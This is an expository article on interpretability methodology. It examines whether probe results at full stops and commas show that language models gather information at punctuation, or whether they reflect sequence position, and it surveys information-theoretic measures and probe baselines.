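# Controlling for sequence position when testing whether punctuation gathers information in language models

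## Why a probe at a full stop may succeed for the wrong reason

Researchers have reported that language models store summaries of earlier text at punctuation marks, so that the vector a model computes at a full stop or a comma holds the gist of the sentence or clause that the mark closes. Part of the evidence comes from training a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors at many full stops and finding that it can recover something about the sentences. But a full stop comes at the end of its sentence. Any token in that place would come after the sentence's content, and the probe might have done just as well whatever the token was.

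### What a model computes at each token

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The film was dull." typically becomes five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*, so a model with twelve layers produces sixty hidden states for this sentence, including twelve for the full stop.

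Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the update as a running sum. In each layer, two components compute something from the current vectors and add the result to them. One is a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The other is attention, which in the standard design is the only component that moves information between tokens. Anything the hidden state at the full stop holds about the word "dull" must therefore have come through attention.

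Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, write attention as a weighted sum. The model computes a *query* from the vector of the token it is updating, and a *key* and a *value* from the vector of every token it may draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the corresponding value gets. For the token in place $t$, with weights $s$ that add up to one and values $v$, the result is

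$$a_t = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_t v_t$$

The sum stops at $t$ because a model that could use the next token while learning to predict it would have nothing left to learn. Its designers therefore set the weight of every later token to zero. Under this restriction, called *causal attention*, each token draws only on itself and on the tokens before it (its *prefix*). Stacking layers does not get around the restriction, since every vector in the sum is computed under the same restriction. The hidden state at position $t$ thus depends only on the first $t$ tokens.

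Attention as described so far ignores word order, so designers have to give the model information about position. Cotterell and colleagues explain that the simplest way is to add to each token's starting vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position. A hidden state can therefore carry some information about its position in the text as well as about the text's content.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

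A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property of a text from a language model's hidden states. Suppose someone has ten thousand one-sentence film reviews, half of them favourable. They run each review through a language model, save the hidden state at the full stop from one layer, and fit a linear classifier to predict "favourable" or "unfavourable" from it. Then they test the classifier on reviews they held back. If it gets 90% right, those hidden states contain information about the verdict in a form that a linear classifier can extract.

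A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual ones. Two of them are the accuracy of always guessing the most common label and the accuracy of the same kind of probe on a model with random weights, which is often surprisingly high. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a third, which trains the probe on random labels, a task it can solve only by memorising. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If selectivity is low, the probe may have learned the task itself while relying little on information in the hidden states.

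These controls are good practice, but they help little with full stops. A probe at a full stop can beat guessing the most common label, beat the random-weights model and show high selectivity without revealing anything about punctuation, because none of these controls compares the full stop with another token. The random-weights baseline comes closest, but it uses the same position in the same sentence, so it tests what training added rather than whether the full stop mattered.

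Position can also inflate a probe's score directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes had to predict whether patching would succeed, that is, whether putting a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning into another run of the model would have the desired effect. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the chain than with later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position and predicting the typical success rate there. To control for this, the experimenters used a second probe, for which they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Shuffling preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels, so only the first probe's margin over the second is evidence about the states themselves.

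The same concern applies to punctuation, though that experiment wasn't specifically about it. When position predicts the answer, a probe that detects position will seem to have found something more interesting.

### Where the summary-point claim comes from

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models gather a phrase's sentiment at commas, full stops and certain nouns before using it, and named this the "summarization motif". *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) reported the same kind of gathering for sentences and rules in a logic task, and called punctuation tokens "summary points".

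The idea is a reasonable one. A model may need a sentence's overall meaning many times later on, and it would be convenient to keep that meaning in one place. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the full stop is the natural place, as the earliest position at which information about the whole sentence is available. (Strictly, the hidden state at the last word already draws on every word. What it lacks is the fact that the sentence ends there: "The film was dull" might have gone on "only in the middle".)

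Attention also offers a way to gather information at full stops. The query depends on the token, so training could in principle give full stops a query that spreads attention over the whole sentence or picks out the most important words, while an ordinary word's query favours whatever helps predict the next word. If models have learned this, a full stop will hold more information about its sentence than another token would in the same position.

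A full stop is a plausible place for a summary because it follows all the sentence's content. Any other token in the same position would follow that content too, so a probe that succeeds at the full stop may not show that punctuation itself gathers information.

### The confound in one sentence

Suppose a probe is trained to decode a review's verdict, and the review is again "The film was dull." The hidden state at "The" cannot contain the verdict because the model has processed only that word. A probe there could at best exploit a slight tendency for reviews that open with "The" to be positive or negative. The hidden state at the full stop can contain the verdict because "dull" comes before it. If "and" or "but" replaces the full stop, the hidden state at that word can contain the verdict too.

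There is a small piece of mathematics behind this. *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Belinkov notes that one can view training a probe as estimating the mutual information between hidden states and a property. Write $V$ for the verdict, $h_t$ for the hidden state at place $t$ and $y_1, \dots, y_t$ for the tokens up to that place. Since the model computes $h_t$ from those tokens alone,

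$$I(V; h_t) \le I(V; y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

The right-hand side is an upper limit on what a hidden state can contain about the verdict. It can never fall as $t$ grows, because a longer stretch of text includes the shorter one, so it is highest at the full stop, where the sentence ends. A hidden state may contain much less than this limit allows. The one at "and" might hold almost nothing about the verdict, and we would have to measure whether it does.

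Some invented numbers show how the raw comparison can mislead. Suppose a probe's accuracy depends only on position, so that it scores 50%, which is chance, at every token before the verdict and 90% from the verdict onwards. In the example, it scores 50% at "The", "film" and "was", and 90% at "dull" and the full stop. The four words average 60%, so the full stop scores 30 points higher than the words even though punctuation has no effect. If "and" replaced the full stop, the probe would also score 90% there, and the gap between the two tokens would be zero.

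What a probe can decode depends on token type (full stop, comma, noun and so on), which acts through the query, and on position, which acts through the prefix. If token type and position varied independently, averaging over enough text would separate their effects. In natural text they do not, because writers put a full stop where a sentence is complete. An English sentence often begins with "the" but practically never with a full stop. An average over all full stops is therefore an average over late positions in the sentence, and part of any difference between full stops and other tokens may come from position.

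"Position" here can mean how much text has gone by or how recently the relevant word occurred, and these can differ. In either sense, a probe at a full stop leaves open whether another token in the same place, after the same text, would hold less information than the full stop.

A researcher can test this counterfactual by replacing the final full stop with another token and rerunning the model. With causal attention, the replacement leaves the hidden states at all earlier tokens unchanged, so the full stop and its substitute can draw on the same earlier states.

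Choosing a word to replace the full stop is harder. "The film was dull the" is probably rare in training data, so a poor score at the final "the" might reflect the oddity of the text. "And" is more natural, but it signals that the sentence continues, while the full stop signals that it has ended. If a probe then scored higher at the full stop, the cause could be either the mark itself or the end of the sentence, and telling them apart would require a further comparison.

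### Presence, aggregation and use

Much of the confusion about summary points comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is *presence*, which means that the hidden state at the full stop contains information about the earlier text. A probe that beats sensible baselines establishes this. For most properties of a short sentence, it would be surprising if the probe failed, because causal attention gives the full stop access to all the earlier text and the model has to predict what comes next.

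*Aggregation* is a stronger claim, that the full stop holds more information about earlier text than its position alone would predict. Most readers will take "summary point" to mean this, but a probe that looks only at full stops cannot establish it. Neither can a comparison of token types that ignores position. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) scored tokens by how well a decoder could reconstruct the preceding text from them, and compared the scores by part of speech. Punctuation and determiners (words such as "the") scored among the highest and nouns among the lowest, and the paper suggests that models may use these minor tokens to aggregate memory. That may be right, but the ranking supports aggregation only if these types of token did not also differ in position. Determiners do not end sentences as full stops do, so lateness in the sentence is unlikely to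 explain the whole ranking, though some other aspect of position might.

The remaining claim is that the model uses the information at the full stop when it produces its output. Belinkov treats the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses as a main limitation of probing, since the researcher trains the probe separately and the original model only supplies the hidden states. According to Barez and colleagues, this gap can arise when a hidden state holds information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. To show use, a researcher has to interfere with the model, for example by erasing the hidden state at the full stop (ablation) and checking whether the output changes. The answer may also depend on the model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 relies on punctuation much more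 heavily than Gemma does.

Use implies presence, because a model cannot rely on information that is not there, but it does not imply aggregation. A model might take the verdict from the full stop only because the full stop comes late in the sentence and is easy to attend to, even though "and" in the same position would have held as much information and worked as well. Erasing the full stop would then damage the output, which would be evidence of use but not of aggregation. Testing for aggregation would require measuring what other tokens hold in the same position. Showing that the model relies on full stops in particular would require erasing those other tokens as well and finding that this does less harm.

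## The different kinds of position that punctuation is correlated with

Testing whether a full stop gathers information means comparing it with other tokens in the same position, and "position" can mean at least four things. A full stop differs from the average word in all four, and the size of each difference depends on the kind of text.

### Four ways to count

A token's *index*, $t$, is its position in the input, counting from 1. Its *distance from sentence start* is $d = t - b$, where $b$ is the index of the first token in its sentence. The first token of a sentence therefore has distance 0.

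A token's *lag* is how far it comes after the content the researcher wants to decode. If that content ends at index $f$, a token at index $t$ has lag $\ell = t - f$, so the token right after the content has lag 1. The last quantity is the token's distance to the *readout position*, the token from which the researcher takes the model's answer, usually the last one in the input. If the readout position has index $e$, this distance is $r = e - t$.

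A researcher might try to decode the verdict on the film from each token of the input "The film was dull. Anna left early, and Tom stayed." The content is "dull", at index 4, and the readout position is the final full stop, at index 13.

| Token | Index | Distance from sentence start | Lag | Distance to readout position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | −3 | 12 |
| film | 2 | 1 | −2 | 11 |
| was | 3 | 2 | −1 | 10 |
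| dull | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| . | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Anna | 6 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| left | 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| early | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| , | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| and | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Tom | 11 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| stayed | 12 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| . | 13 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

A negative lag means that the token comes before "dull".

The two full stops have little in common apart from being full stops. A probe might do better at the first because "dull" had only just occurred, or at the second because the model takes its answer from there. The word "and" has the same distance from sentence start as the first full stop, but twice the index and six times the lag. Matching tokens on distance from sentence start alone would treat "and" and the first full stop as comparable.

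Experimenters can also vary lag on purpose. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used a separate probe for each offset between the token whose hidden state the probe received and the token it predicted. One probe, for example, predicted the immediately preceding token.

### Short prompts and long documents

In a one-sentence prompt, the full stop always has the highest index. Because the sentence begins at index 1, a token's distance from the sentence start is its index minus one, so no analysis of such prompts can tell the two apart.

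If the prompt ends with a full stop, the full stop is also the readout position. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the model produces the next token only from the last token's hidden state. Whatever the model needs for its answer therefore has to reach that token by the final layer, whether or not the token is a punctuation mark.

Chat models are an exception, because their software wraps the user's text in a template that adds fixed tokens after it. In Qwen3, the last token is a newline that follows the word "assistant". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained probes to tell short-term from long-term choices. The best layer gave about 93% accuracy at the template's newline and 99.2% at the last token of the choice. The newline has the higher index and could draw on all the same text, so a later position doesn't guarantee better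 decoding. But the newline also has a longer lag and is a different type of token, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the six-point drop.

Full stops are spread throughout a long document, so they correlate much less with index in the document than with distance from the start of the sentence. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens in fifty sentences of twenty tokens, each ending in a full stop. The full stops have an average index of 510 and the other tokens average 500, a gap of 1% of the document's length. Every full stop is 19 tokens from the start of its sentence, while the other tokens average 9. This gap is also ten tokens, which is half the length of a sentence.

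If decoding changes slowly over the whole document, a token's index in the document explains almost none of the difference between full stops and words. But distance from the sentence start could explain all of it if decoding improves through each sentence and resets at the next. Variation in sentence length helps, because a word late in a forty-token sentence can be further from the sentence start than the full stop of a short sentence. But most words are not that far into their sentence, so using a long document does not remove this part of the confound.

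Lag depends on the task. When a decoder has to reconstruct all the preceding text, as in Razzhigaev and colleagues' ranking of token types, the content is not in a single place, so lag has no single value. Index then determines how much text the decoder must recover, and a higher index could make the task harder.

### Why one template cannot separate the four

The definitions above amount to three equations:

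$$t = b + d, \qquad \ell = t - f, \qquad r = e - t$$

Experiments built on a single template fix $b$, $f$ and $e$, so any one of the four quantities determines the other three. In every row of the table, for example, index minus lag is 4 and index plus distance to the readout position is 13.

Suppose a researcher fills the template "The film was ___. Anna left early, and Tom stayed." with thousands of one-token verdicts, trains a probe at each token of the second sentence, and finds that accuracy falls by 2 points per token. A natural next step is a regression that gives each quantity its own effect:

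$$y = c + \alpha t + \beta d + \gamma \ell + \delta r$$

Here $y$ is accuracy, $c$ is a constant and the Greek letters are the effects to estimate. Substituting the three equations gives

$$y = (c - \beta b - \gamma f + \delta e) + (\alpha + \beta + \gamma - \delta)\, t$$

The data therefore determine only the sum $\alpha + \beta + \gamma - \delta$, which is −2. Lag might subtract 2 points per token while the other variables have no effect, or index might add 3 points per token while lag subtracts 5. Both fit the data perfectly, and more reviews from the same template won't distinguish them, because every review has the same four values at the same token.

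Token type has the same problem, because the token at index 9 in this template is always a comma. The researcher could fit a straight line to the words' accuracies by position and attribute the comma's deviation from that line to its token type, but this assumes that accuracy changes linearly with position.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, faced a version of this problem when studying attention. An attention score involves two tokens, whose indices and offset are linearly dependent. They first fitted one free value for every offset, then measured how much adding the indices improved the fit. This works because the same offset occurs at many indices. For example, tokens 10 and 7 are three apart, and so are tokens 200 and 197. With a single template and a fixed fact, each lag occurs at exactly one index, so adding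 the index could not improve the fit.

### Breaking the dependencies

The remedy is to vary $b$, $f$ and $e$.

Adding a ten-token preamble of unrelated text before "The film was dull." moves the full stop from index 5 to index 15, but its distance from the start of the sentence stays at 4 and its lag stays at 1. With preambles of many lengths, a regression can estimate the effect of index separately from the other three quantities, which remain correlated with one another.

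A preamble also moves the sentence away from the first token, which models process unusually. As Ruscio and colleagues describe, that token usually receives a large share of the attention from all later tokens, and probes for the text's topic did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention. Llama models put a fixed start marker in the first position, but Qwen models do not, so when a Qwen prompt is a single sentence with no preamble, the sentence's first word receives that attention.

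Moving the fact within a sentence can change the lag without changing the full stop's position. "The film was dull." and "The dull film ended." both have five tokens, so the full stop has the same index and the same distance from the sentence start, but the lag is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. A study that measures how decoding decays with lag needs longer lags, which it can get by putting the fact in an earlier sentence.

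Adding text after a full stop increases its distance from the readout position but, under causal attention, does not change its hidden state, so a probe on that state gives exactly the same prediction. The distance matters when a researcher ablates the state and observes the output. The output is computed directly from the full stop's state if the full stop is in the readout position, but a full stop fifty tokens earlier can affect the output only if later tokens attend to it.

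Sentence length has to vary too. If every sentence has four words, the full stop is always at distance 4 and no word is, however long the preamble. A matched comparison needs words and full stops at the same distance, which occur only when sentence lengths differ.

### Whether hidden states contain position itself

So far, position has mattered because it determines which text a token can draw on. A probe can also use position itself as a clue, as the probes on chains of reasoning could have done, but only if the hidden states contain information about position.

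Whether hidden states contain index depends partly on how the model represents position. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use added position vectors, one learned for every index, so index is there from the outset. Most current models use rotary encoding, or RoPE, which *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) calls the dominant approach and finds in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. RoPE adds nothing to the hidden state. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's index before comparing them. With $R(m)$ for the rotation at index $m$, the match between a query $q$ at index $m$ and a key $k$ at index $n$ is

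$$\langle R(m)\,q,\; R(n)\,k\rangle = q^{\top} R(n-m)\,k$$

RoPE is designed so that token positions affect attention scores only through the difference between the two tokens' indices. A model with RoPE therefore has direct access to how far back a token is, but not to where either token stands in the input.

However, even a model with no positional encoding can recover a token's index. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models, then trained a probe at each layer to predict the index, from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers, the hidden states carried information about index, and by the middle layer the probe was about as accurate as on a model with learned position vectors. Accuracy fell in the last layers of every model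 they tested.

Haviv and colleagues' explanation is that causal attention lets the model count a token's predecessors. For example, if a token spreads its attention equally over itself and everything before it, each weight is $1/t$, so $t$ can be recovered from the size of the first token's contribution. This is easier near the start, because $1/5$ and $1/6$ differ by about 0.03, while $1/500$ and $1/501$ differ by about 0.000004. As this would suggest, their probe was more precise near the beginning of the text than later on. A model whose tokens attend in both directions also performed very poorly when they trained it without positional encoding, as the explanation predicts.

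*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) disputes part of this. Its experiments used models trained on data in which position mattered at either the beginning or the end of the sequence. With causal attention and no positional encoding, the models could learn only the bias towards the beginning. This suggests that causal attention favours early tokens and does not fully replace positional encoding. That limits what a model can do with the signal, although a token's index can still be decodable, as Haviv and colleagues' probes showed.

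Index also leaks into models with RoPE. Ruscio and colleagues found traces of it in the attention patterns of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The traces were strongest in the first five tokens, about four times weaker in the next seven, and small beyond the first 25. Removing the causal restriction cut the leakage to between 9% and 35% of its original size. These results come from attention patterns rather than from a probe decoding index, but they complicate tests on short prompts. A one-sentence prompt lies almost entirely within those 25 tokens, where the model's own signal of index is strongest, and its full stop always comes last.

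More direct evidence comes from *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024), which averaged the hidden states at each index over 32,000 texts to cancel out the content and leave what was common to that index. The paper compared versions of one small model that used RoPE, another relative position encoding, or no position encoding. After the first layer, only the first few tokens had distinctive averages, but by the seventh layer every index did.

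*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) probes for index in encoder models, in which tokens attend in both directions. The share of the variation in index that the probe accounted for ($R^2$) was 0.99 in an encoder with a separate signal for each index, but only 0.06 to 0.32, depending on the layer, in one with RoPE. That fits the view that causal attention is what lets models with RoPE recover index, though these are different models trained in a different way.

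Position is much more prominent in some models than in others. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) used the same kind of averaging to measure the size of the positional part relative to the hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.76 or 0.84 in GPT-2, depending on the texts, and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2. Chauhan and Geiger found their summary points in a version of GPT-2, so it is especially important to control for position there.

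Subtracting the average hidden state at each index before probing is reasonable in varied text, but it fails with a fixed template. If the template always has a full stop at index 5, for example, subtracting the average there removes whatever full stops have in common along with the position. Deleting one direction from the hidden states may not be enough either. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicted index, the leakage fell by only 3%.

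Models can also keep counts that restart within a text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When the researchers replaced this count with another, the model's decision to break the line changed, which shows that the model uses the count. This is the closest evidence for a count of distance from the start of a sentence, but it is only an analogy, because a sentence has no fixed width and a model therefore has less reason to keep a running count of it.

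Hidden states also carry some information about how much text is still to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the predictions were off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. In another model, the estimate jumped by about 73 tokens at the word "Wait", where the model begins to reconsider. Merzouk and colleagues found no such jump at other tokens in roughly the same position, but they acknowledge that the probe might have learned to respond to "Wait" itself. Token type may therefore confound a test for information about position, just as position may confound a test of punctuation.

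Results from a probe at full stops can be misleading if the labels correlate with position. Suppose the favourable reviews in a template say "heartwarming", which a tokenizer splits into three tokens, and the unfavourable ones say "dull", which is one token. The full stop is then at index 7 in the favourable reviews and index 5 in the unfavourable ones, so a probe could recover every label from the index alone.

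Randomly assigning content to positions stops a probe from using position to predict the content. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gave models lists of twenty statements of the form "the object is in Box X" and trained probes on the hidden state at each box's letter. One probe had to predict the statement's position in the list. Another had to predict which object was in the box, and position could not help it because the experimenters shuffled the objects across positions from prompt to prompt. A template with one-token verdicts, split evenly between favourable and unfavourable, also prevents a probe at the full stop from using position, because the full stop always has the same index, but the full stop still has the advantage of coming last.

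## What it means for one hidden state to contain the preceding text

If a probe recovers the verdict from a full stop, the full stop's hidden state contains the verdict. Whether full stops contain more than other tokens depends on what "contain" means. *Mutual information* includes everything a decoder with unlimited computing power could work out from a hidden state, while *usable information* includes only what decoders of a chosen kind can extract. Neither shows what information the model itself uses, which a researcher can find out only by intervening on the hidden state.

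### Mutual information

The mutual information between the verdict $V$ and the hidden state $h_t$ is the amount by which the state reduces uncertainty about the verdict:

$$I(V; h_t) = H(V) - H(V \mid h_t)$$

The entropy $H(V)$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct verdict. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If half the reviews are favourable, $H(V)$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the hidden state fully determines the verdict, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is also 0.693 nats.

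Nothing in this definition limits how the decoder gets from the state to the verdict. It could be an enormous table that lists every possible hidden state next to the text that produced it. The table works as long as no two texts produce the same state. In that case, knowing the state is as good as knowing the text, and the upper limit on what a state can contain becomes its actual value:

$$I(V; h_t) = I(V; y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

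### Why almost every hidden state identifies its text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the function from a prompt to the final hidden state of its last token is normally injective, meaning that different prompts always give different states. The theorem assumes a causal model with at least one attention head per layer, a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that, according to the paper, all activation functions in current language models have. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a last-token state is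 zero.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, which a random draw has zero probability of landing in. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ before the last token, for example, the weights can be chosen so that an attention head puts nearly all its attention on the first token where they differ. Training doesn't change the result, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

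Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and again found no collisions.

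The theorem does not account for the limited precision with which real models store numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits. For the hardest pairs of prompts, the separation between their hidden states also shrank as the context grew. A hidden state late in a long document may therefore identify its text only by differences too small to be useful in practice.

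With causal attention, the state at any token is the last-token state of the text up to that point. The theorem therefore applies to "was" and "and" as much as to a full stop. If "and" replaces the full stop in "The film was dull.", either token's state identifies the four words before it. The state at a full stop has more mutual information with the text than the state at an earlier token because more text precedes it. At the same position, the only difference in mutual information comes from the identity of the last token. So mutual information cannot show that punctuation gathers information, even if it does.

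*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output. Under the same assumptions, the probabilities a model assigns to the next token almost surely identify the whole prompt. Few people would call these probabilities a summary of the prompt, which suggests that a summary must meet a stronger standard than injectivity.

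### Recovering the text in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt exactly. It starts with the hidden state at the first token and runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces a matching state. It then uses the recovered token to find the second in the same way, and so on. Recovering a prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $T$ times as many trials as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and the algorithm uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

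SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position in one layer. By the time it reaches the full stop, it has recovered "The film was dull", so it uses the full stop's state only to identify the full stop. SIPIT's perfect score is therefore not evidence that the sentence can be recovered from that state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues say this is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the states at all positions.

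With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, SIPIT needs at most 640,000 trials for this five-token sentence. A blind search for the whole sentence, using only the state at the full stop, could take more than $10^{25}$ trials. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws a similar distinction, counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse function in practice.

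### Usable information

If nearly every position identifies its prefix in principle, token types can differ only in how easy it is to decode the prefix from them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure of this. A researcher first chooses a family of decoders $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve without the hidden state, minus the lowest it can achieve with it:

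$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(h_t \to V) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f(V)\right] \;-\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f(V \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $f(V)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct verdict. Xu and colleagues require that a decoder can always ignore the hidden state, so usable information is never negative. If the family of decoders contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

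Suppose again that half the reviews are favourable, so the loss without the hidden state is 0.693 nats. A linear decoder at the full stop is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. Its loss is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325$$

and the usable information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The table adds some more invented results, including some for "and" in the same position. In each case the decoder's confidence matches its accuracy.

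| Decoder | Token | Accuracy | Loss (nats) | Usable information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | full stop | 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Linear | and | 80% | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Large network | full stop | 99% | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Large network | and | 99% | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The linear decoder extracts 0.175 nats more from the full stop than from "and", as we would expect if the full stop aggregated information. The large network extracts the same amount from both. These results are compatible because the verdict could be present at both tokens but easier to decode linearly at the full stop. A claim that punctuation aggregates information therefore has to specify the decoder. A linear decoder is a reasonable choice because attention computes its keys and values with linear maps, though a model can perform more complicated computations across its many layers.

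Usable information also explains how a full stop could gather information. Processing a text cannot increase its mutual information with the verdict, but Xu and colleagues point out that it can increase usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but only the decrypted version is of much use to someone without the key. Similarly, the computation at a full stop cannot add to the information in the earlier words, but it can make that information easier to decode.

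Researchers estimate usable information by training a probe and measuring its loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues show that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more complex families of probes. Full stops are far more common than most individual words, so a probe for full stops may do better simply because it had more training data. A fair comparison uses the same number of examples for every token type.

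### What the standard baselines exclude

A baseline might stop a probe from using position to predict the label but still leave late tokens with an advantage, because more text precedes them.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether probes memorise by giving each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. On hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, a probe with one hidden layer predicted parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy and the random labels with 92.8%. A linear probe did almost as well on parts of speech, at 97.2%, but scored only 71.2% on the random labels, which shows that it was much less able to memorise.

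This design doesn't work for full stops because they are all the same word. They would all get the same random label, and a probe would score 100% by always predicting it. The labels have to depend on something that varies between full stops. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gave one random label to each position in the chain of reasoning, so a control probe could succeed only by identifying the position a state came from. The other control in that experiment, which shuffled the real labels within each position, was a stricter test. All 50 of the real probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Controls of this kind account for position as a clue, but not for the fact that a late state has more text to draw on than an early one.

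*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises selectivity, arguing that the best strategy for Hewitt and Liang's random task is to memorise the labels and guess the most common one for new words, which makes the task trivial and unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the selectivity measure ranked one probe as the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

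Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it is. They ask how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who has the hidden states but not the labels. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any prediction. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, $n_1$ labels in the first block, $S$ blocks, and $p_i$ for the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks, the total is

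$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{their hidden states})$$

A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early. For ELMo's first layer after the word vectors, accuracy was 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the random labels took 515,000 bits to send and the parts of speech only 96,000. Code length therefore shows when a probe's accuracy depends on a lot of training data. But a full stop's late position could also shorten the code, because the verdicts take fewer bits to send given any hidden state after "dull".

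The third method, from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measures what a hidden state adds to a baseline representation $B$. One probe gets the baseline and the hidden state together, and another gets the baseline with a vector of zeros in place of the state. The difference in their losses estimates the usable information beyond the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(h_t \to V \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(V \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(V \mid B, h_t)$$

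where $H_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the lowest loss the decoders can achieve with the inputs shown. The more common approach is to train one probe on the state and another on the baseline, then subtract. That penalises the state for lacking things that the baseline has. When Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's initial word vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at the first layer after them and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline between layers was in information that the word vectors already supplied.

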